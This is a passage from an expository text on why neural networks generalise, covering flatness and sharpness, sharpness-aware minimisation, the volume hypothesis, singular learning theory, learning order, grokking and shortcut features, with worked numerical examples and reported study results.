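Each theorem on implicit bias covers one kind of model and one training method. Many researchers have looked instead for a property of the solution itself that predicts good generalisation, however training reached that solution. The oldest candidate is flatness. A more radical proposal is that most solutions generalise well, in which case almost any method of fitting the data would work.

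### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described flat minima as large, unbroken regions of weight settings over which the error barely changes. One reason to expect such minima to generalise is that the loss on new data has its minimum in a slightly different place from the training loss, and this shift raises the loss less when the curvature is low. If the minimum shifts by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 4, the loss on new data at the trained weights is about 0.02 above its minimum, compared with 2 if the curvature is 400.

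Another reason is that the weights at a flat minimum can be described in fewer bits. If the loss has 100 times less curvature along one weight, that weight's rounding error can be ten times as large for the same increase in loss, which saves about 3.3 bits. A network that fits the data with weights that take few bits to describe has less room to memorise noise.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness can change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α does not change the output. In the earlier two-weight network, α = 2√2 turns (√2, √2) into (4, 0.5). Both pairs compute 2·max(0, x), so they have the same test error on any data, but their sharpness is 4 and 16.25 respectively. The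 pair (100, 0.02) computes the same function with a sharpness of 10,000.

Measuring flatness by volume fails for a different reason. In the two-weight network, the pairs with a loss below some small ε form a band around the curve w₁w₂ = 2. The band gets thinner as w₁ grows, but it never ends, and its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the corresponding volume is also infinite in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and say that a similar proof covers deeper ones. Every minimum is then infinitely flat, so volume cannot be used to tell good minima from bad ones.

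Low sharpness itself therefore cannot be what makes a network generalise. It might still predict test error among the networks that ordinary training produces, because training reaches some rescaled copies more easily than others. For example, gradient flow from (1, 1) ends at (√2, √2).

### Sharpness as a predictor of test error

Early comparisons linked flatness to better generalisation. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a study by Yiding Jiang and others in which sharpness measures predicted generalisation best among more than 40 complexity measures. That study used convolutional networks without skip connections on small image datasets. Gintare Dziugaite and others later objected that its protocol could hide cases where a measure failed.

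In 2021, Jungmin Kwon and others proposed adaptive sharpness, a measure that avoids the rescaling objection. It is the largest rise in loss when each weight can change only in proportion to its size. For very small changes around a minimum, it depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|, where H is the Hessian. In the two-weight network, all four entries equal (w₁w₂)² = 4 at a perfect fit, so the eigenvalue is 8 at (√2, √2), at (4, 0.5) and at every other solution.

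Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent networks. In one test, they took 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, and checked for each pair whether the sharper model also had the higher test error. The rank correlation was close to zero or negative, both on ImageNet and on test sets with a shifted image distribution.

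They also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned from BERT and from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. In several cases, sharper models did consistently better on data from a different source. Sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error, and a high learning rate improved generalisation in some cases and harmed it in others. This could explain the favourable early results. Where a high learning rate improves generalisation, it also lowers sharpness, so flatter networks look better even if flatness itself has no effect.

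### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Correlations cannot settle whether flatness helps, but engineers can also train for it directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

They also added a penalty on the size of the weights. Finding the exact maximum at every step would be too slow, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates it:

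1. Compute the batch gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖, which is roughly the worst point within distance ρ.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary step with the gradient from the uphill point.

Each step needs two gradient computations instead of one. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also gave SGD up to twice as many epochs and kept its better score. These are test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs with basic data augmentation:

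| Network and data | SAM | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 18.8 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

These are large gains for networks that engineers had already tuned heavily. It is less clear that flatness causes them. The rescaling objection also applies to the SAM objective. In the two-weight network, the highest loss within ρ = 0.1 of the weights is about 0.02 at (√2, √2) and 0.08 at (4, 0.5), so the objective favours the first pair of weights even though both pairs compute the same function.

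Two details of the method also fit badly with the simple explanation. The exact gradient of the approximated objective contains second-derivative terms, which SAM leaves out to save time. In an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues put these terms back, and performance got worse. SAM also works better when each processor finds the worst point for its own part of the batch than when all processors share one. SAM therefore seems to benefit from flattening the loss on small groups of examples, which the sharpness of the full training loss does not measure.

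Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a theorem that bounds the expected loss on new data by the worst nearby training loss plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ². Lowering this bound does not necessarily lower the loss on new data, but the bound suggests that sharpness and weight size should be considered together.

### Norm against sharpness

Small steps from small initial weights tend to lead to solutions with a small norm, while large steps rule out sharp solutions. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, studied what happens when these two effects conflict. Their theoretical example is a diagonal network with one weight per input, f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, trained on a single data point.

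The example from the previous section has input (1, 2) and label 5. Here we assume that the true rule is x₁ + x₂, so the label is 2 too high. The perfect fits satisfy w₁² + 2w₂² = 5, and their sharpness is 4(w₁² + 4w₂²). The last column gives the expected squared error on new inputs, excluding label noise, if x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Perfect fit | w₁² | w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Error |
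|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0 | 2.5 | **2.5** | 40 | 3.25 |
| Lowest error | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 34.4 | **0.8** |
| Smallest sharpness | 5 | 0 | 5 | **20** | 17 |

The solution with the smallest norm puts all the weight on the larger input, while the one with the smallest sharpness puts it all on the smaller input. The best solution lies between them. A step size of 0.058 makes every solution with sharpness above about 34.4 unstable, and among the rest, the best solution also has the smallest norm. In simulations of this kind of model, Matveev and colleagues found that a carefully chosen step size led gradient descent close to the best solution. With much larger steps, gradient descent diverged before reaching the flattest solution.

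They then looked for the same trade-off in real networks. They trained their basic network, which had two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent. Within each comparison, every run started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss, so that only the learning rate differed.

The results changed abruptly at a critical learning rate of about 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches on the way to the same loss. Below that rate, the final norm and sharpness hardly depended on the learning rate η. Above it, the sharpness fell roughly as 2/η while the norm grew. Matveev and colleagues saw the same pattern in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with several definitions of norm and sharpness.

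The effect on test error was less uniform. With squared error on MNIST, test error was clearly lowest at an intermediate learning rate. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared error. The solutions with the smallest norm were never the best. These experiments didn't use momentum or random batches, but they make it unlikely that either property alone explains good generalisation.

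Matveev and colleagues cite work by Lijun Ding and others showing that, in low-rank matrix recovery, the flattest solutions lie close to those with the smallest nuclear norm. Flat solutions may generalise well in this setting because they have low rank.

### From flatness to volume

In a network with many weights, a small difference in flatness makes a very large difference in volume. If one basin of the loss is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 21,000 times as large. A training method with no bias toward particular basins would almost always end up in a wide one.

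Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated the volumes of such basins. They moved a trained network's weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss exceeded 0.1. They compared networks trained on different amounts of data, but measured every basin using the loss on the same small dataset.

A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images scored 97.7% on test images, and one trained on 60 images scored 67.5%. Both networks fit those 60 images, but the better one sat in a much smaller basin of the loss computed on them. The basin's small volume could explain why training on 60 images never finds it. The measurement also contradicts the idea that the flattest solution generalises best.

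Other comparisons supported the usual view that larger basins generalise better. With the dataset fixed, SAM and small batches led to larger basins and higher accuracy. Networks trained on additional wrongly labelled images fitted the original data but had small basins and generalised badly. Small basins therefore contain some of the best solutions and many of the worst, and the link between flatness and accuracy depends on how the networks were trained.

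Training does not always find the largest basin. On modular arithmetic and a task with two interleaved spirals, some networks trained on larger datasets had larger basins than the network that training found. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins can together occupy more space than one large one. The relevant quantity would then be the total volume of all solutions of a given quality.

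### The volume hypothesis

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and others proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy by far the most volume. The most direct test is to draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits the data, a procedure known as guess and check. If the hypothesis is correct, that network should do about as well on new data as a trained one. Generalisation would then come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, and gradient descent would only be a fast way of finding a fit.

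Random guessing can generalise because randomly drawn networks compute some functions more often than others. Suppose one random draw in a million computes exactly the right function. A network with a 10% error rate fits 200 random examples with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. A million draws would therefore include, on average, fewer than 0.001 networks that fit the data despite an error rate of 10% or more, so the first network to fit almost certainly has an error rate below 10%. If only one draw in 10²⁰ were right, about 500 examples would give the same assurance. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of guesses.

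The argument depends on reasonably many weight settings computing the right function, which is often the case when that function is simple. In experiments by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and others, the probability that a random network computes a function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity.

Chiang and others reported that guess and check matched gradient descent on small tasks, and that wider networks did better. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein disputed this in 2024, attributing the result to how Chiang and others had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. In their own experiments, guess and check generalised worse than SGD, and extra width helped only SGD.

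Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples from two classes. A classifier that guessed independently on each example would get all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and would get 600 examples from ten classes right once in 10⁶⁰⁰. In 2026, Entao Yang and others avoided this limit with a method from molecular simulation that estimates how much volume corresponds to each level of test performance. On larger datasets, they found that the typical solution with a low training loss often did at least as well as a network trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, the typical solution's advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

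### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two sides disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. To test this, they needed to measure typical solutions at intermediate dataset sizes, where guess and check is infeasible. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume is a count of networks. Their base model, a small convolutional network, has 75,958 weights, so it has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

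Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Pakman and colleagues estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed for counting the states of a material at each energy:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few random weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates, and otherwise undo it.
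3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f > 1.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue, until f is almost 1.

Repeated visits raise the estimate for common combinations, which makes the walk less likely to return to them. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. Several walks ran in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the slowest case took 645 hours.

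Pakman and colleagues then looked for the most common test accuracy among the networks that fit every training example. The number of these networks falls so steeply on both sides of this peak that one chosen at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it. For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that adjusts real-valued weights by gradient steps but uses only their signs in the network. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, with full-batch gradient training. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

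| Data and network | 30 examples: random | 30: gradient | 300: random | 300: gradient | 600: random | 600: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
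| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 79.6 |

Even with 30 training examples, random fits are far more accurate than guessing, which would score 10%. Gradient training adds another 21 to 30 percentage points at that size, but only 5 to 14 with 600 examples. For the base model on MNIST, the gap shrinks from 30.2 points to 13.5. The test accuracies of random fits also vary less as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the generalisation as the amount of data grows.

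The trend is clearest between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the gap for the deeper network on MNIST grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points. When Pakman and colleagues trained with small random batches instead of the full batch, the gap grew over that range in three of the six cases. The accuracies of their gradient-trained networks often varied by several points between runs, so some of these reversals may be noise.

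Measuring accuracy in percentage points also makes the gap look smaller as both methods approach 100%. With 30 MNIST examples, the random fits of the base model made 1.7 times as many errors as the gradient-trained networks, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base model. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that the optimiser matters less with more data, and it covers only small networks with binary weights.

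### When random fits provably generalise

Theoretical results also differ between networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies guess and check in matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements.

They proved that increasing the width makes random fits generalise worse, until they do no better than a random network chosen without using the data. Each entry of the product is a sum with one term per hidden unit. With a single hidden unit, a 2 × 2 product has rank one, so if three entries are 1, 2 and 2, the last must be 4. With very many hidden units, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Gradient descent from a small initialisation still recovers the matrix in this setting, as earlier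 theorems had shown for two linear layers. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that gradient descent can generalise where random fitting fails.

Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because each multiplication stretches the largest direction more than the others. A deep random network that fits the measurements is therefore likely to recover the right low-rank matrix. The probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers.

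Both theorems have narrow conditions. The width result requires an activation with σ(−z) = −σ(z), which excludes the ReLU, and a fixed tolerance for fitting the data. The depth result requires linear layers, a rank-one target and weights rescaled so that their product has norm one. In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, the same pattern appeared with the leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers.

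Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. They draw weights uniformly from all the settings between −M and M that fit n examples to within a small tolerance, in a network with width W and depth D. If a smaller network with width w and depth d can compute the true function, a random fit makes errors beyond the tolerance on a fraction of new inputs of at most about

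wdWD/n

up to constants and logarithms. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator is 200,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights.

The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. In each layer, w units copy the small network and strongly negative biases keep the other W − w units at zero. The weights leading out of those units have no effect, so they can take any value. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, this leaves 99% of the weights between hidden layers free, so one solution for the small network corresponds to a huge volume of solutions for the large one. But a network with error rate t fits n examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, as in the guessing argument above, so with enough data the bad networks that fit occupy less volume than the good ones.

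A random fit can also generalise when some training labels are wrong. If the network fits all n labels, including m wrong ones, the bound becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n. The factor W makes the bound weak for wide networks. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of the labels wrong, it is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

The two papers' results on width are compatible. Alexander and colleagues increase the width while keeping the data fixed, and in that case Madhow and Wang's bound grows until it is useless. The papers also use different activations and scale the random weights differently. Madhow and Wang call uniform random fitting an unrealistic learning rule and study it to isolate what the architecture contributes. Their result helps explain why networks still generalise under so many different optimisers, but it does not show that real training behaves like a random draw.

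### Volume near a solution

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume in a way that avoids the infinities in Dinh and colleagues' argument. It keeps the weights within a bounded region, or gives them a prior probability distribution, and asks how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero. Usually the volume behaves like

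V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that is often 1. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly. Three losses with two weights, each between −1 and 1, illustrate this:

| Loss | Weights with loss below ε | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁² | a strip | 0.40 | 0.040 | ½ |
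| w₁²w₂² | a cross | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½, with m = 2 |

The first loss fixes both weights, so the area shrinks in proportion to ε. The second leaves w₂ free, so the area shrinks only in proportion to √ε. The third is zero along both axes, and the extra space where they cross contributes the logarithm. All second derivatives are zero at the crossing, so the Hessian there is the same as that of a completely flat loss. Points like this make a model singular, and neural networks have many of them.

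The coefficient λ does not change under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates, including the rescaling in Dinh and colleagues' objection. In the two-weight network, λ is ½ at both (√2, √2) and (4, 0.5). It is therefore closer to a count of the constraints that a solution places on the weights than to a measure of how steeply the loss rises around it.

The connection between λ and generalisation comes from Bayesian statistics. In Bayesian sampling, the probability of a weight setting is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss on n examples, measured as a negative log-likelihood. The total probability of the region around a solution with loss L₀ is then roughly e^(−nL₀)·n^(−λ). With n = 10,000 and equal losses, a solution with λ = ½ is about 100 times as probable as one with λ = 1. The two would be equally probable if the second had a loss 0.00046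 lower. The difference in loss needed to offset a larger λ shrinks as n grows, so Bayesian sampling favours simpler solutions until there are enough data for the lower loss of a more complex one to outweigh its larger λ.

This theory describes random draws from a probability distribution, which SGD does not make. Gradient descent would sample exactly from the Bayesian distribution if the right amount of Gaussian noise were added at every step, in the limit of tiny steps and very long training. Batch noise is different because its strength varies between directions and depends on the current weights. With squared error, it disappears at a perfect fit, where every example's gradient is zero. Training can then stop at the first perfect fit it reaches, without exploring the others in proportion to their volume.

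On the loss w₁², gradient descent moves w₁ to zero and leaves w₂ at its starting value, however far the strip of low-loss points around w₁ = 0 extends. When a loss has several basins, the chance of reaching one depends on the share of starting points that lead into it. That share can be large even if the basin's low-loss region is small.

Chris Mingard and others argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like a Bayesian sampler. Pakman and colleagues point out that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that do not directly apply to practical networks. They measured a clear difference between gradient training and uniform sampling in small networks, but nobody has made the same comparison at the scale of a modern language model. Some predictions about training, including counting arguments about the goals of AI systems, are based on how many solutions of each kind exist.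 These predictions are reliable only if SGD tends to find the kinds of solution that occupy more volume in parameter space.

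## The order in which networks learn features

Gradient descent learns some patterns in the data long before others. Volume describes where training could end, but not the order in which the network learns these patterns along the way. For simple linear networks, we can calculate that order exactly.

### Why strong patterns come first

Take the earlier network with two weights and no ReLU, now with the loss ½(s − w₁w₂)². The number s is the strength of a pattern, which measures how closely one direction in the inputs goes with one direction in the outputs. The product a = w₁w₂ is the amount of the pattern that the network has learned. Under gradient flow, w₁ changes at the rate w₂(s − a) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − a), so a changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, which gives

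da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a two-layer linear network can learn each pattern in its data according to a separate equation. Each pattern's strength is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The equations are exact if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights are balanced and aligned with the patterns. They are a good approximation when the weights start small and random.

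Getting from a₀ to half strength takes ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s) units of time. With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 takes 0.46 units and a pattern of strength 1 takes 3.45. The table shows a network learning both patterns at once, with the two losses added together.

| Time | Learned, s = 10 | Learned, s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.002 | 46.7 |
| 0.6 | 9.42 | 0.003 | 0.66 |
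| 1 | 10.00 | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The loss drops steeply, hardly moves for a while and then drops again. The network learns each pattern at a rate proportional to how much of it has already been learned, so the amount learned stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

This order depends on having two layers. Min and colleagues compare the factored model with one that trains a single weight matrix on the same target. In the single-matrix model, if the weights start near zero, the learned strength of a pattern at time t is a = s(1 − e^(−t)), where s is its strength in the target. Every pattern therefore reaches half its full strength at time 0.69, regardless of s.

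Learning patterns one at a time also depends on the weights starting small and the patterns having clearly different strengths. Min and colleagues prove that, if the weights start small enough, the network spends some time close to the best approximation that uses only the strongest pattern, then the two strongest, and so on. When the strengths are similar, the network learns the patterns almost together. For example, if all the weights start at about 0.001, then by the time the weights for the strongest pattern reach normal size, those for a pattern one-tenth as strong are still about 0.002, but those for a pattern nine-tenths as strong have already reached about 0.5.

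Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on 32 items whose features followed a family tree with five levels. The predicted curves closely matched those of a linear network, and a network with a smooth nonlinear activation behaved similarly. They warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

### From saddle to saddle

The flat stretch in the table is a saddle. The network has learned the strong pattern, the weights for the weak one are nearly zero, and so the gradient is nearly zero too. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why the networks at successive saddles become more complex:

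1. If a narrow network has reached a point with zero gradient, a wider network has matching points that compute the same function. For example, the extra hidden units can have zero weights.
2. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time.
3. Near a saddle, small deviations from this arrangement grow. In the cases they analyse, the fastest growth typically adds one effective unit, and the network then approaches the next saddle.

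What counts as a unit depends on the architecture. Linear networks add one rank at a time, and ReLU networks add kinks, where the slope of the output changes. Convolutional networks add image filters, and attention models add attention heads.

The delay between units also has different causes in different models. It comes from the different strengths of the patterns in linear networks, and from the random initial weights in simplified attention models. As in the earlier loss with three weights, a smaller initial value means a much longer escape, so the unit that happens to start largest can finish growing while the others are still close to zero. Similarly, Bocchi and colleagues found that each hidden unit in their single-pass network aligns with the target independently. The unit that starts best aligned determines when the plateau ends, so adding units shortens the plateau only modestly.

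Step 3 rests partly on heuristic arguments. For the first escape, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that, in the fastest direction away from the origin, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. In layer 16, it is therefore at least twice as large as any other. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), a proof covering all of training in deeper networks is an open problem. Networks that start with larger weights can also learn smoothly, without plateaus.

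### Simple functions before complex ones

By 2019, experiments had shown a similar order in ordinary nonlinear networks. In 2017 Devansh Arpit and others trained image classifiers on data with some random labels. Accuracy on clean held-out images rose, then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels. Nasim Rahaman and others trained networks to fit sums of waves, and the networks fitted the low frequencies before the high ones. Preetum Nakkiran and others found that, early in training, a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's accuracy. The network kept this simple rule as it learned more complex ones.

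*Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reproduces the late fitting of noise in a tiny network trained on 100 examples, once with noisy labels and once without. The two runs were nearly identical at first and separated only late in training, when the network began to fit the noise.

Researchers define "simple" in several ways, and these definitions can disagree. One definition, low frequency, describes the learned function. Maria Refinetti and others instead ranked the statistics of the data from simple to complex, and found in 2023 that networks first used differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complicated relationships. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the sceptical possibility that networks simply learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data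 happen to be simple.

### Language models

Language models also learn simple statistics first. The same position paper cites 2025 work by Chang and Bergen, who found that early in training, models form a small subnetwork that predicts each token from the previous one alone.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn more complex skills is also predictable. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They gave these tasks to ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using versions saved at different points in training, up to the first trillion tokens. They counted a skill as learned when a model's accuracy first passed 80%.

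The models learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to letters, then to change the forms of words, and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. The order was similar across models, even though some had trained on quite different data. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the skills in the same order, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

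The model usually learned a composite task no earlier than its component tasks (54 of 76 cases), but in 19 cases it learned the composite before one of them, and in 3 before both. Liu, Sun and colleagues could also use tasks with similar internal representations to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop. The predictions were worse when based only on simple tasks, so composite tasks seem to share something that their parts do not capture.

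The shared order depends partly on how learning is measured. The correlations dropped substantially when a skill counted as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score. Skills that a model never learned were also tied for last place, which may raise the correlation between models that fail on the same hard tasks. The study does not separate the effects of gradient descent and the data, since all the models were trained on large amounts of text in which some skills are useful far more often than others.

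### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data long before it generalises. In 2022 Alethea Power and others taught small transformers arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96. They trained each one on part of the table of answers and tested it on the rest. When a network trained on half the division table, its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

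Neel Nanda and others worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. It was a transformer with one layer that added two numbers a and b modulo 113, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network works as follows:

1. It represents each number by waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
2. It multiplies and combines the waves to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for the sine.
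3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies.

The cosine in step 3 is 1 for the right answer, because going once round the circle of 113 numbers leads back to the same point. With one frequency, some wrong answers would score 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one of them usually scores much lower at others.

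Nanda and others tracked this circuit through training by measuring the loss with only its frequencies kept, and with only those frequencies removed. The network first memorised the training pairs. The circuit then grew gradually while test accuracy stayed poor. Test accuracy jumped only at the end of this gradual process, as the memorised answers faded from the weights.

Researchers disagree about what causes the delay. One explanation is weight decay. Once the network fits the data, the loss gradient is small and weight decay has more influence. Memorising each extra example takes more weight, whereas the circuit needs the same weights however large the table is, so decay gradually favours the circuit. Vikrant Varma and others used this idea in 2023 to predict that a grokked network would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a much smaller dataset. Their experiments confirmed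 this.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Tanishq Kumar and others produced grokking without it in 2023. They proposed that the network first fits the data in the kernel regime, using the features it started with, and only later learns features that generalise. In their experiments, changing the scale of the network's output changed how long the network took to generalise after fitting the training data.

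A delay can also occur without any new features. Suppose a linear model has errors a and b in its two weights, and the second input varies very little in the training set. The training loss is ½(a² + 0.0001b²), but the loss on new data is ½(a² + b²). With a step size of 1, the first step removes a, and the training loss is then almost zero. The error b shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so it takes about 46,000 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Noam Levi and others analysed this kind of slow decay in linear models in 2023. If an answer counts as correct only when its error is below some limit, the slow improvement can look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

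All three mechanisms can produce the delay, and more than one may operate in the same network. The linear example shows that late generalisation alone does not prove that a network has discovered a new method. For modular addition, the evidence of a new method comes from the circuit. Grokking is also not always a jump between saddles. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes work that explains it as a phase transition involving many units at once. The delay also requires repeated training on a fixed dataset, since in a single pass the network fits and generalises at nearly the same time.

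### When the easy feature is a shortcut

Learning easy features first causes problems when an easy feature predicts the label only in the training data. Once the network uses such a shortcut, most training examples have a low loss and produce only small gradients, so further training does little to push the network towards other features.

Harshay Shah and others showed an extreme case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They joined each picture of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, so that either half was enough to predict the label. They then randomised one half at a time in the test images and measured the AUC, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when they randomised the photographs but fell to about 0.5 when they randomised the digits, which showed that the trained networks used only the digits.

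In more realistic data, the shortcut is usually imperfect. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and others built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images have the matching background:

| Bird | Background | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | land | 3,498 |
| Landbird | water | 184 |
| Waterbird | water | 1,057 |
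| Waterbird | land | 56 |

A classifier that looks only at the background is right on 95% of these images and wrong on all 240 birds in unusual surroundings. It would be right on only half of the test set, which has equal numbers of each background for each kind of bird. Polina Kirichenko and others trained a ResNet-50 on the data in 2022. Its average test accuracy was 98.1% with the groups weighted as in the training set, so it was right on at least 98% of birds in their usual surroundings. Its accuracy on the worst group was only 74.9%.

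More data of the same kind may or may not help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A model costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some extra bits for each label that it predicts imperfectly, and the learner picks the model with the lowest total. Here are some made-up costs for the bird task:

| Model relies on | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per label | Cheapest for |
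|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 1,000 | 0.20 | under about 27,000 images |
| Shape of the bird | 5,000 | 0.05 | about 27,000 to 500,000 images |
| Shape plus fine details of where each photograph was taken | 25,000 | 0.01 | over 500,000 images |

The theory predicts that as the amount of data grows, networks first drop the shortcut because relying on it no longer gives the best compression. With very large amounts, they also learn complex clues that may fail in a new setting. Marty and colleagues report that networks followed this sequence on coloured digits with added watermarks. The theory concerns the amount of data, not the order of learning within one run, and it assumes that networks compress almost optimally.

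### Retraining the last layer

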